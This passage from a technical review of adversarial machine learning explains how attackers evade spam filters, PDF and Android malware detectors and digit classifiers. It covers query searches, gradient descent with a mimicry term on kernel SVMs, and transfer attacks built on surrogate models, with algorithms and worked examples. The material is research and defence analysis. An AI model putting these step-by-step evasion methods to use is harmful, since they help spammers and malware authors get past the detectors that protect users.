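| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

At the same false positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than naive Bayes, yet adding nine words was enough to get half of its blocked spam through. It was easy to evade because it had some very large negative weights, and by the distance formula, the cost of evasion under ℓ₁ is the score divided by the largest weight. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it remained easier to attack than naive Bayes. Ranking the filters by accuracy on ordinary mail would therefore have favoured the one more vulnerable to attacks that use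 test messages.

Both filters also blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which no email provider would tolerate, although Lowd and Meek attribute part of that to users' labelling mistakes. The filters were more vulnerable when the false positive rate was limited to 5%, presumably because allowing fewer false positives means raising the threshold, which leaves blocked spam closer to it.

The only defence Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. In a separate test, they added up to 100 words from lists of 1,000 good words to each blocked message. With the strongest words, the amount of spam blocked fell by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining on 5,000 messages that included disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. But the spammer in this test kept using the old word lists, and Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that the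 filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### From linear boundaries to convex regions

Measuring the weights works because a linear classifier has only one weight per feature. A curved boundary may not be describable with so few numbers. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed that an attacker can sometimes find an evasion whose cost is close to the minimum without learning the boundary.

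A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the samples it flags or the samples it accepts form a convex region. For a linear classifier, both regions are convex. A centroid anomaly detector accepts everything within a sphere, so its accepted region is convex. Some classifiers with quadratic boundaries are also convex-inducing.

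Suppose the flagged region is convex and the attacker measures cost with ℓ₁. All the samples within cost C of x⁰ form a diamond-shaped body. With D features, it has 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature up or down. If the classifier flags every corner, convexity guarantees that it flags everything inside the body too, so no evasion costs C or less. The attacker can therefore rule out the whole body with 2D queries. The multi-line search of Nelson and colleagues uses this fact as follows:

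1. Start with a lower bound C⁺, a cost at which every sample is still flagged, and an upper bound C⁻, the cost of a known accepted sample.
2. Try the cost C = √(C⁺C⁻) and query the corners at that cost.
3. If the classifier flags all of them, C becomes the new lower bound.
4. If it accepts one, C becomes the new upper bound. The attacker stops querying at this cost and drops every direction in which the classifier flagged the corner, since convexity rules out a cheaper evasion there.
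5. Repeat until C⁻/C⁺ is at most 1 + ε.

For the sample (1, 1, 0, 0), suppose the attacker starts with bounds of 0.25 and 4 on the minimum cost and wants to get within 10% of it. He tries C = 1, and the classifier flags all eight corners. He then tries C = 2 and finds that lowering x₁ by 2 gets the sample accepted. Costs of 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09 also work, and he stops after five rounds, knowing that the minimum lies between 1 and 1.09. If he starts each round by lowering x₁, the search takes 12 queries.

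The number of rounds is

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C₀⁻/C₀⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

where C₀⁻ and C₀⁺ are the starting bounds. The search needs at most 2D·L queries. Nelson's group also gave a variant that takes several steps in one direction before it checks the others, which brings the number down to the order of L + D√L. They proved that no algorithm can manage with fewer than the larger of D and L in the worst case, so there isn't much left to gain. The variant's saving is itself modest at ordinary settings. With 1,000 features, starting bounds a million-fold apart and ε = 0.01, L is 11. The simple search then needs at most 22,000 queries, and the bound in their proof for the variant comes to about 18,000.

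If the accepted region is the convex one, as with the sphere, checking the diamond's corners isn't enough, because the diamond may touch the accepted region between them. The attacker can instead take random samples from the accepted region and repeatedly cut away the part farther from x⁰, until he finds a sample close enough to x⁰ or the remaining region is so small that almost certainly none exists. This takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is efficient in theory but comes to ten billion for 100 features.

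The choice of distance turns out to matter as much as the shape of the region:

| Distance | Flagged region convex | Accepted region convex |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | order of L + D√L | order of D⁵ |
| ℓ₂ | exponential in D for any fixed ε | order of D⁵ |
| ℓ∞ | exponential in D for ε below 1 | order of D⁵ |

For ℓ₂ distance, when the flagged region is convex, any algorithm needs at least α^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum distance, where D is the number of features and α = (1 + ε)²/((1 + ε)² − 1). With 100 features, getting within a factor of two can take more than a million queries, and getting within 10% can take about 10³⁷. An ℓ₂ ball is round, so no small set of corners encloses it, and the attacker has to check an enormous number of directions. If he checks only the 2D corner directions, he can be sure of getting within a factor of about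 √D, which is ten for 100 features. For every other ℓₚ distance with p > 1, the number of queries is also exponential in D if ε is small enough.

These lower bounds apply to the whole family of classifiers with a convex flagged region, so they give no protection to a linear filter. An attacker can measure the filter's weights as Lowd and Meek did, then use the distance formula for ℓ₂ or ℓ∞.

### Where the theorems don't apply

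An SVM with an RBF kernel usually falls outside these results. Its boundary can bend in both directions or break into several pieces, so both regions can be non-convex. The classifier is linear in the kernel's feature space, but the attacker can't choose points there freely because most of them correspond to no real input. Nelson and colleagues listed SVMs of this kind as an open problem. An attacker who knows g, or has a good estimate of it, can follow its gradient but may not find the minimum-cost evasion.

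The search also assumes that the attacker can query any point in a continuous space. Emails and programs are discrete, so a search that halves intervals soon requires an impossible query, such as a message with 1.19 fewer occurrences of a word. Lowd and Meek's result for yes-or-no features avoids this problem, but only for linear classifiers and only when every feature has the same cost to change.

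Noisy answers would make these algorithms fail, because one wrong answer can make the attacker discard the right direction. Lowd and Meek doubted that deliberate noise would be much of a defence. If the filter gives a wrong answer with a fixed probability, the spammer can send more test messages and average the results. If it makes more mistakes near the boundary, he may infer from the inconsistency that he is close. Both kinds of noise also add errors to the filtering of everyone else's mail.

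A limit on queries seems a more serious obstacle. Under the theorems, an attack is efficient if it needs only a polynomial number of queries, but a provider may close an account after a few hundred suspicious messages. Nelson's group point out that their searches stay close to the attacker's ideal sample, which makes his intentions easier to recognise. Lowd and Meek reckon that a spammer could reasonably send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spam messages through, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Both sets of theorems also assume that the filter stays fixed, but it may be retrained while the attacker is still testing.

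## Kernel SVMs: evasion by gradient descent

To evade an SVM with a nonlinear kernel, an attacker needs only the gradient of its score g, the vector that gives the rate at which g changes with each feature. He doesn't need to invert the kernel's nonlinear transformation. Biggio and colleagues published an attack based on this gradient in 2013. The same year, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested their detector of malicious PDF files, an SVM with an RBF kernel, and the most aggressive evasion they could think of worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the kernel's transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli later replied that the attack had been suited to linear classifiers, so its failure didn't show how well a better attack would do.

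### The gradient of the score

The score of an SVM is a weighted sum of kernel values plus a constant, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of the kernel's gradients:

∇g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ)

The attacker can compute this for most common kernels.

| Kernel | k(x, xᵢ) | ∇k(x, xᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·xᵢ | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ | p(x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) | −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ) |

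With a linear kernel, the sum is w everywhere, so the best direction never changes. With a polynomial kernel, each support vector's contribution depends on where the sample is, so the best direction changes as the sample moves.

With an RBF kernel, moving against the gradient takes the sample away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones. A support vector at distance r influences the direction in proportion to r·exp(−γr²). This influence peaks at r = 1/√(2γ) and then falls very quickly, so a sample far from all the legitimate support vectors is barely pulled towards them.

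The idea of following the gradient came from medical imaging. More than a decade earlier, Golland's *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* had described an RBF classifier trained to distinguish schizophrenia patients from healthy people by the shape of the hippocampus. Medical researchers couldn't see from the classifier alone how the shapes differed, so Golland looked for the small change that would make a given shape look more like the other group, with as little irrelevant change as possible. In the kernel's feature space, this means moving as close to parallel to w as real inputs allow.

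For linear and RBF kernels, Golland proved that this direction is the gradient of g. For polynomial kernels of degree two or more, it generally isn't, and finding it requires an eigenvector calculation at every point. The difference matters more to a medical researcher than to an attacker, who wants a lower score and can tolerate irrelevant changes as long as they fit his budget. Biggio's group turned the single small change into a sequence of steps and added the constraints on the attacker.

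### The attack step by step

The basic version of the attack works as follows:

1. Start from the malicious sample x⁰.
2. Compute ∇g at the current point and scale it to length 1.
3. Move the sample a fixed distance t in the opposite direction.
4. If the new point lies outside the budget or breaks another constraint, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest point that the constraints allow.
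5. Stop if the step lowered the score by less than a small amount ε. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The projection depends on the distance measure. For an ℓ₂ budget, the allowed points form a ball around x⁰, and the projection shortens the total change without altering its direction:

x⁰ + d_max (x − x⁰)/‖x − x⁰‖

Projecting onto an ℓ₁ budget shrinks every change by the same amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero, so fewer features end up altered. If a feature, such as pixel brightness, has a permitted range, the attacker also has to keep it within that range.

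The linear classifier g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.8x₃ − 0.5x₄ − 1 from the previous section gives the sample (1, 1, 0, 0) a score of 2. With an ℓ₂ budget of 1, the attack moves the sample in a straight line in the direction −w. The sample crosses the boundary after a distance of 0.82 and continues to a distance of 1, where its score is −0.43. An attacker with limited knowledge runs the same procedure on his surrogate's score ĝ.

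If features such as keyword counts have to be whole numbers, the attacker can't follow the gradient exactly. He could try every allowed change to the sample and keep the best, but with many features this takes a lot of evaluations. In the 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues instead use the gradient to choose which feature to change. Among the features that the attacker is allowed to change in the direction that lowers the score, they pick the one with the largest gradient component in absolute value and change it by one unit. If the attacker can only add keywords, this rules out every feature with a positive component. A whole unit can carry the sample past a minimum to a point with a higher score, so they skip any change that raises the score.

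### How descent can miss an evasion

For a linear classifier with an ordinary distance budget and continuous features, there is no local minimum for the search to get stuck in. A kernel SVM with a single feature is enough to show what can go wrong with a curved score. Suppose it has a malicious support vector at 0, a legitimate one at 2, equal weights and γ = 1:

g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 2)²) + b

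With b = 0, the detector flags every sample up to x = 1 and accepts everything beyond. The slope of the score is

g′(x) = −2x exp(−x²) + 2(x − 2) exp(−(x − 2)²)

At x = 0.5 the slope is −1.10, so descent moves the sample to the right. The sample crosses the boundary at 1 and, if the budget is large enough, stops just beyond 2 with a score of about −0.98.

At x = −0.5 the slope is +0.77, so descent moves the sample to the left, away from both the malicious support vector and the legitimate one. The score approaches zero but never becomes negative, so the search fails at any budget, even though the boundary is only 1.5 units to the right. The same happens from every starting point to the left of the score's peak, at about x = −0.03.

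If b = −0.1 instead, the slope doesn't change and the sample at −0.5 still moves left, but it now evades the detector near −1.52, where there are no training data. The detector accepts the sample there only because g approaches b far from all support vectors and b is negative.

This evasion is real if the attacker knows g exactly, but may not be if the attacker is using a surrogate. Suppose the surrogate has b = −0.1 and the real detector has b = 0. The surrogate accepts everything to the left of −1.52, but the detector flags all of it. On the right, the surrogate's boundary is at 0.93 and the detector's is at 1, so a sample near 2 evades both. The general reason, according to Biggio and colleagues, is that training puts few constraints on g where there are no data, so the attacker can have little confidence in its estimated value there.

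### The mimicry term

Their remedy was to make the search prefer points that resemble legitimate data. The attacker estimates the density of legitimate data by placing a bump on each legitimate sample he has and averaging the bumps. He then minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over the n samples that the classifier labels as legitimate, and the bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. The weight λ sets how much resemblance counts, and λ = 0 gives the plain attack. Biggio's group called the extra term the mimicry component because similar attacks on network intrusion detectors were already called mimicry attacks.

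In the one-feature example, let the density be exp(−(x − 2)²/4), a single wide bump centred on the legitimate sample at 2. At x = −0.5 its slope is 0.262, so the slope of F is 0.769 − 0.262λ, which is negative if λ is above about 2.9. With λ = 3, the sample moves right. Its score first rises from 0.78 to 0.98, which could not happen under plain descent, and then falls until the sample crosses the boundary at 1.

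The λ required depends on the width of the bump. At −0.5 the density is still 0.21, while the legitimate support vector contributes only 0.002 to g. If the bump were as narrow as the kernel, λ would have to exceed about 80. The required λ also depends on the starting point, and a start at −1 needs λ above about 4.65. As a rule of thumb, Biggio and colleagues suggest choosing λ so that λ/(nh) is at least comparable to the range of values that g takes.

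Mimicry usually requires the attacker to change the sample more. With b = −0.1, the sample at −0.5 can evade the detector by moving 1.02 to the left, but the boundary on the legitimate side is 1.43 away. With a budget of 1.2, plain descent succeeds, but the search with λ = 3 fails because it runs out of budget at 0.7, where the score is still 0.33. Biggio and colleagues warn in the 2014 chapter that the mimicry term can have this effect, especially when the budget is tight. An attacker with perfect knowledge can run the search with several values of λ and keep the result with the lowest score, but an attacker with a surrogate can't tell from its score alone which result will evade the real detector.

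### A digit and a set of PDF files

The first experiment demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. A "3" stood for the malicious class and a "7" for the legitimate one. The attack could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white, and each of the 500 steps used 10 grey levels. Without mimicry, the classifier soon classified the image as a "7", though it hardly looked like one. With mimicry (λ = 10), the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

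The digit experiment targeted a linear SVM trained on 100 images, so mimicry wasn't needed to find an evasion. Biggio and Roli later described the resulting images as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, but according to the 2013 paper, the SVM used a linear kernel. The experiment illustrates how the mimicry term works and doesn't measure the security of any detector.

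The PDF experiment attacked nonlinear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious files from a public dataset called Contagio and 500 benign ones from the web, and split them five times into equal training and test sets. A PDF file consists of linked objects, and keywords give their types. The detector counted about 100 different keywords, capping each count at 100. The attack could only increase the counts, because removing an object tends to corrupt the file. The budget d_max, the maximum number of added keywords, ranged from 0 to 50. Biggio and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.5% and measured how many malicious files the classifier missed.

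With perfect knowledge and no mimicry, the attack almost always evaded the linear SVM after 5 to 10 keyword additions, whatever the value of C. It repeatedly added the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", because the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere. The RBF SVM withstood more additions, though the number of files it missed also rose steadily with the number of additions allowed.

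The attacker with limited knowledge trained a surrogate on 100 files, a fifth as many as were used to train the target, with the target's predictions as labels. These attacks succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge. Using the true labels instead made little difference, because the target classified almost all the files correctly.

Adding the mimicry term with λ = 500 made the attack on the linear SVM less successful at both levels of knowledge, because it led the search along a less direct path. Against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, it considerably raised the success rate for an attacker with perfect knowledge, which suggests that plain descent had been getting stuck. For an attacker with limited knowledge, the 2014 chapter reports no significant improvement over plain descent on the RBF SVM, even though uncertainty about g was one of the reasons for adding the term.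 The ban on removing keywords may have contributed, because a file that already has too many of some keyword can't be made to match a typical legitimate one.

The experiment showed that an attacker could evade a nonlinear detector without having a copy of it, but the exact rates are less reliable. Each test set contained about 250 benign files, so a false positive rate of 0.5% amounts to about one false alarm, and the threshold depended on one or two unusual files. The surrogate's data also came from the same collection as the target's, and the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier. Later studies examined whether attacks transfer when the attacker knows less. Biggio and Roli add that Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

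### Why the neural networks looked safer

The PDF experiment included neural networks with one hidden layer. They seemed much more robust to plain gradient descent than either kind of SVM. For most of the malicious files, the attack stopped after a few steps without finding an evasion.

The cause was the shape of the network's output. Such a network computes a sum s(x) and passes it through a sigmoid function, which compresses it into the range from 0 to 1:

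g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−s(x)))

The detector compares g, the sigmoid of the network's output s, with a threshold. By the chain rule, ∇g = g(1 − g)∇s. If the network strongly classifies a file as malicious, with s = 10 for example, then g is 0.99995 and the factor g(1 − g) is about 0.00005. A step in the right direction lowers g by so little that the stopping rule ends the search.

This factor shortens the gradient without changing its direction. An attacker could remove this source of flatness by running the descent on s instead, which ranks all files in the same order as g and therefore gives the same decisions. This might not be enough for every file, because the hidden units also use sigmoids and can go flat in the same way. The mimicry term instead provided a direction to follow where g was flat. With it, the attack evaded the networks far more often at both levels of knowledge.

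Both tests used the same networks, which would also have accepted the altered files in the first test if the search had found them. The low success rate of plain descent was therefore due to the search and was not evidence that the networks were secure.

The same mistake came up again with deep networks. Biggio and Roli mention distillation, a defence that made gradients hard to follow but was vulnerable to attacks computed on a smoother surrogate. Testing for misleading gradients is now a normal part of evaluating a defence.

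### How kernel width changes the result

An RBF SVM also has flat regions, which grow as the kernel gets narrower. Han and Rubinstein (2017) measured this effect in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*. They trained SVMs with different values of γ to distinguish pairs of digits, then attacked them by plain descent with perfect knowledge and the ability to change any pixel. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a misclassification within 30 steps, because longer attacks succeeded more often but made changes that a person would easily notice. The table shows the results for the digits 3 and 4 from MNIST.

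| γ | Accuracy without attack | "3" misclassified as "4" | "4" misclassified as "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

A larger γ means a narrower kernel. As γ rose from 0.01 to 0.5, the attack went from always succeeding to almost always failing, while accuracy on unaltered digits hardly changed. Against linear SVMs, the attack always succeeded. On USPS, a set of digits scanned from envelopes, the success rate for turning a "6" into a "7" fell from 92.9% to 8.2% as γ rose from 0.01 to 0.06.

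The change was smaller on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails. Gradient descent got 41.8% of spam past the filter at γ = 0.2 but only 13.3% at γ = 100, so the attack failed on most spam even with the widest kernel tested.

Han and Rubinstein explain the failures by the gap between the classes. If the distance between malicious and legitimate support vectors is large compared with the kernel's width, a sample can get trapped in the flat region between them or move in the wrong direction from the start. They also derive the value of γ at which the direction changes. For the one-feature example and a start at −0.5, their formula gives

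γ = (log 0.5 − log 2.5) / (0.5² − 2.5²) ≈ 0.27

With a wider kernel, say γ = 0.2, the sample moves right and evades the detector, whereas with γ = 1 it moves left and never does. If b = 0, both detectors flag exactly the samples up to x = 1, so they make the same decision on every input and are equally secure. They differ only in whether plain gradient descent moves the sample past x = 1.

On real data, changing γ also moves the boundary, so a narrower kernel might bring some real robustness too. The success rate of plain descent can't separate the two effects. The paper claims that a narrower kernel gives robustness to the gradient-descent attack, which is a weaker claim than robustness to evasion in general.

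They also looked for a way to predict a model's vulnerability before attacking it. For each support vector of one class, they measured the distance to the nearest support vector of the other, then calculated the share of these distances that were at most 2/√γ. A low share usually went with a low success rate. For turning a "3" into a "4", the share fell from 96.7% at γ = 0.035 to 0.3% at γ = 0.125, while the success rate fell from 76.0% to 14.8%. But the share is at best a rough guide to whether descent will work, because there are large exceptions in both directions. In one USPS test the share was 98.3% and only 8.0% of attacks succeeded. In an MNIST test with the digits 5 and 7, the share was 0.2% and 41.8% succeeded.

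### A better search against the same models

A further experiment by Han and Rubinstein shows how much the search matters. They trained SVMs to recognise all ten digits. Such a model computes a score for each digit and chooses the highest. Plain descent lowers the top score f₁, but it may lower the runner-up's score f₂ at the same time, and then the ranking never changes. They therefore minimised the quotient f₁/f₂, whose direction of descent is proportional to

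f₁∇f₂ − f₂∇f₁

If both scores are positive, moving in this direction raises the runner-up's score and lowers the leader's. Raising the runner-up's score gets more weight because f₁ is larger than f₂.

On MNIST models with γ = 0.5, plain descent succeeded against about 24% of digits, while the quotient method succeeded against 100% with changes of about the same average size. These SVMs had therefore looked fairly robust only because plain descent was a weak attack. The quotient method also reached 100% for every other γ tested between 0.01 and 10.

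Between 65% and 72% of the attacks crafted on a surrogate RBF SVM also succeeded against a target RBF SVM with the same settings but different training images.

The quotient method can work against the attacker when f₂ is negative, because lowering the quotient can then mean raising f₁, which the attacker wants to lower. On the USPS model, where the second-highest score was always negative, the method still succeeded against 71.2% of digits, compared with 38.2% for plain descent.

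Minimising the quotient of two class scores doesn't work when there are only two classes, as in most spam filters and malware detectors, because the scores are then g and −g and their quotient is always −1. Han and Rubinstein therefore don't show whether a better attack would have broken the narrow-kernel models in their two-class tests. The mimicry term was an obvious thing to try, because it can lead a sample across the gap where g is flat, but they tested only plain descent. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks that don't use gradients, and its measurements suggest that well-tuned kernel machines do have some robustness of their own.

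## Attacking without access to the model

Most attackers cannot compute the gradient of the detector they want to evade, but they can train a surrogate and attack that instead. The attack succeeds if it transfers, meaning the real detector also misclassifies the altered sample.

### Building a surrogate

The attacker trains the surrogate on data similar to the target's, minimises the surrogate's score ĝ(x) within his budget and sends the result to the target. He can label the data with the target's outputs or with the true classes. The target's outputs are better if the target makes systematic mistakes. Suppose a spam filter wrongly blocks most newsletters. A surrogate trained on true labels would associate newsletter phrases with legitimate mail, and a spammer who added them would make the filter more likely to block his message. With true labels, however, the attacker doesn't have to query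 the target before the attack. In the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues, 100 files labelled by the target were enough to train a useful surrogate.

The query searches of Lowd and Meek and of Nelson and colleagues use the target's answers to locate its boundary directly. They give the attacker a guarantee on the cost of the evasion, but only for linear or convex-inducing classifiers, and they may need very many queries. An attacker with a surrogate uses queries only to label training data, if he uses them at all. He can attack any type of classifier and reuse the surrogate for any number of samples, but he has no guarantee that the results will work on the target.

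### A step on one model, measured on another

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer by treating the target's score as approximately linear around the original sample. An attacker with an ℓ₂ budget takes a step of length d_max against the surrogate's gradient:

δ = −d_max ∇ĝ/‖∇ĝ‖

The target's score changes by about δ·∇g, which means that it falls by

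d_max · ‖∇g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target could lower its score by d_max · ‖∇g‖ with a step of the same length, so cos θ is the share of the effect that survives the transfer. For two linear classifiers, the formula is exact and θ is the angle between their weight vectors.

Take the four-feature classifier from the earlier sections as the target and give the attacker a surrogate with somewhat different weights:

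g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.8x₃ − 0.5x₄ − 1

ĝ(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5x₃ − 0.8x₄ − 1

Both models give the sample (1, 1, 0, 0) a score of 2, and both weight vectors have length 2.43. Their dot product is 4.8, so cos θ = 4.8/5.89 ≈ 0.81 and the angle between them is 35°. The table shows what happens as the attacker moves the sample against the surrogate's weights.

| Length of the step | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
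|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| 1 | −0.43 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | −1.64 | −0.97 |

If the attacker stops as soon as the surrogate accepts the sample, the target still blocks it. To evade the target, he has to move the sample by 1.01, compared with 0.82 if he knew the target's weights. Demontis and colleagues let the attacker use the whole budget to minimise the score because samples that barely cross the surrogate's boundary transfer less well. If the angle between the two models' weight vectors were 60°, half the effect would survive. At 90° none would, and at larger angles the step would raise the target's score.

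The cosine applies to ℓ₂ distance. With an ℓ₁ budget of 1, the attacker would lower x₂, which has the largest weight in the surrogate. This lowers the target's score by 1. Changing x₁ would be best and would lower the score by 2, so the attacker achieves only half the possible effect, although the angle is still 35°.

### Three quantities that predict transfer

Demontis and colleagues use the loss ℓ = −y·g(x), where y is +1 for a malicious sample, so raising the loss of a malicious sample means lowering its score. They define three quantities:

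- The size of the target's input gradient, S = ‖∇ℓ‖, measured in the dual norm of the attacker's distance. A larger S means that the same step can do more damage.
- Gradient alignment, R = cos θ, the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the surrogate's loss and the target's loss.
- The variability of the surrogate's loss, V = E[ℓ̂²] − E[ℓ̂]². This is the variance of the loss at a given sample when the surrogate is retrained on different data from the same distribution.

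V doesn't appear in the formula for a single step. It is included because if the surrogate's loss changes a lot from one training set to another, its minima probably move too, and a sample that reaches a minimum of the surrogate's score may be nowhere near a minimum of the target's. V is also the only one of the three quantities that an attacker can estimate alone, by training several surrogates on different parts of his data.

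S needs careful interpretation because multiplying g by ten makes the gradient ten times larger without moving the boundary. The size of the gradient therefore matters only relative to the score. Demontis and colleagues warn that S and V can be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

### SVMs with strong and weak regularisation

Regularisation favours simpler models during training. In an SVM, it is strong when C is small. Demontis and colleagues trained linear and RBF SVMs, along with other classifiers, to distinguish 8s from 9s in MNIST. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others, using true labels and without querying the targets. The table shows how often the targets misclassified the altered digits at an ℓ₂ budget of 2, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The RBF models had γ = 0.01.

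| Surrogate | Linear target, C = 100 | Linear target, C = 0.01 | RBF target, C = 100 | RBF target, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, C = 100 | 27% | 11% | 6% | 6% |
| Linear, C = 0.01 | 80% | 70% | 53% | 50% |
| RBF, C = 100 | 63% | 51% | 48% | 38% |
| RBF, C = 1 | 76% | 66% | 58% | 53% |
| None (perfect knowledge) | 100% | 79% | 81% | 66% |

The strongly regularised surrogates did better against every target. Against a linear SVM with C = 100, an attacker who guessed both the algorithm and C correctly succeeded 27% of the time, while one who guessed C = 0.01 succeeded 80% of the time.

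Gradient alignment explains much of this. The weight vectors of two linear SVMs trained on different images with C = 100 had an average cosine of 0.14, or an angle of about 82°, even though each SVM misclassified only 3% of unaltered digits and the two therefore agreed on nearly all the data. With C = 0.01, the cosine was 0.88, or about 28°.

The attack worked 80% of the time even though the cosine between the linear surrogate with C = 0.01 and the linear target with C = 100 was only 0.32. By the formula, a step of length 2 at that angle lowers the target's score as much as a direct step of length 0.64. That was enough because the target was easy to evade. With perfect knowledge and a budget of 1, the attack fooled it 96% of the time, compared with 19% for the linear SVM with C = 0.01. Within each learning algorithm, the more strongly regularised model had smaller input gradients and was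 harder to evade.

The attacker doesn't need much data either. Attacks built on strongly regularised surrogates transferred about as well when the surrogates were trained on a fifth of the images as when they were trained on all of them.

The second test used Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. The attacker could change a malicious app only by adding up to 30 features, and the detectors had a false positive rate of 0.5%. When the attacker used a linear surrogate with C = 0.01, 94% of the malicious apps evaded the linear SVM with C = 100, 90% evaded the linear SVM with C = 0.01, and about two thirds evaded the RBF SVMs. A linear surrogate with C = 100 did slightly better against the linear SVM with C = 100 (96%), but only 25% of its samples evaded the linear SVM with C = 0.01, which already missed 12% of unaltered malware.

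Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were much easier to evade on digits than on Drebin. On digits, they misclassified around half of the altered images at a budget of only 1, whichever surrogate was used. Demontis and colleagues found that some trees separated the digits by whether a pixel was above 0.002, and an ℓ₂ attack changes almost every pixel slightly. On Drebin, where the ℓ₁ attack changed only a few features, no more than about 15% of the malware evaded them. A transfer rate measured with one kind of change is therefore a poor guide to the rate with another.

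### Transfer between different types of model

A tree and an SVM differ much more than two SVMs do. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) compared neural networks, logistic regression, linear SVMs, decision trees and nearest neighbours on all ten MNIST digits. Nearest neighbours gives an image the label of the most similar training image.

The attack on a linear SVM moved each image against the weight vector for its correct digit. The attack on neural networks and logistic regression used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the model's error. The attack on nearest neighbours used the same method on a smoothed version of the model, which has a gradient. The attack on a decision tree found a nearby leaf with a different label and changed the pixels that the tree tests on the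 way there.

Papernot and colleagues first varied only the training data, training five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images. More than 94% of the samples crafted on one logistic regression model fooled the others, compared with at least 49% for neural networks. SVMs, trees and nearest neighbours were less vulnerable to samples crafted on models of their own type. For SVMs, Papernot and colleagues suggest that the wide margin may be the reason. Another possible reason, based on the angles Demontis and colleagues measured, is that the surrogate and the target were poorly aligned.

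They then trained one model of each type on the same 50,000 images. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the samples crafted on logistic regression, which isn't very surprising, since both are linear models trained on the same data. The decision tree misclassified 87.42% of those samples. Depending on which model the samples were crafted on, the tree's error rate ranged from 47.20% to 89.29%, and the neural network's from 0.82% to 38.27%. A vote among all five models still misclassified 44.14% of the samples crafted on logistic regression.

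These attacks changed the images a lot, by up to a quarter of the range from black to white at every pixel (ε = 0.25). The attack on the tree made much smaller changes, so its transfer rates aren't comparable with the rest.

Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a study of large image models in which samples meant to produce a chosen label rarely produced the same label on another model. A detector with two classes has only one wrong answer, so this difficulty doesn't protect it. The survey also mentions a proposal that attacks transfer because different models learn the same fragile patterns from the data. But the linear SVMs that were 82° apart show that similar data alone don't ensure good transfer. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich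 and Pelillo, 2020) reports that noise computed against clustering algorithms also fools SVMs, random forests and neural networks.

### A target that returns only labels

An attacker with very little data can create more and have the target label it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* extends it to other types of surrogate. The attacker starts with 100 images of digits, asks the target to label them and trains a surrogate on the results. He then changes each image slightly in the direction that most affects the surrogate's output for that label, has the target label the new images, and retrains the surrogate. Each round doubles the data, so three rounds bring the total to 800 queries. Six rounds would bring it to 6,400, but extending only some of the images reduces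 this to 2,000.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained automatically from uploaded MNIST images. Both classifiers recognised about 92% of unaltered digits. After 800 queries, samples crafted on a logistic regression surrogate with ε = 0.3 fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time. Amazon's documentation later revealed that its classifier was also logistic regression, so the surrogate had happened to match it. Google hadn't disclosed its method.

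SVMs made poor surrogates for other types of model. An SVM trained in this way gave the same label as a target SVM for 79.80% of the test digits, but agreed with a neural network or logistic regression on only about 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Demontis and colleagues later attacked both of these types successfully with SVM surrogates trained on ordinary data, so the problem was probably how the method generated new images for SVMs.

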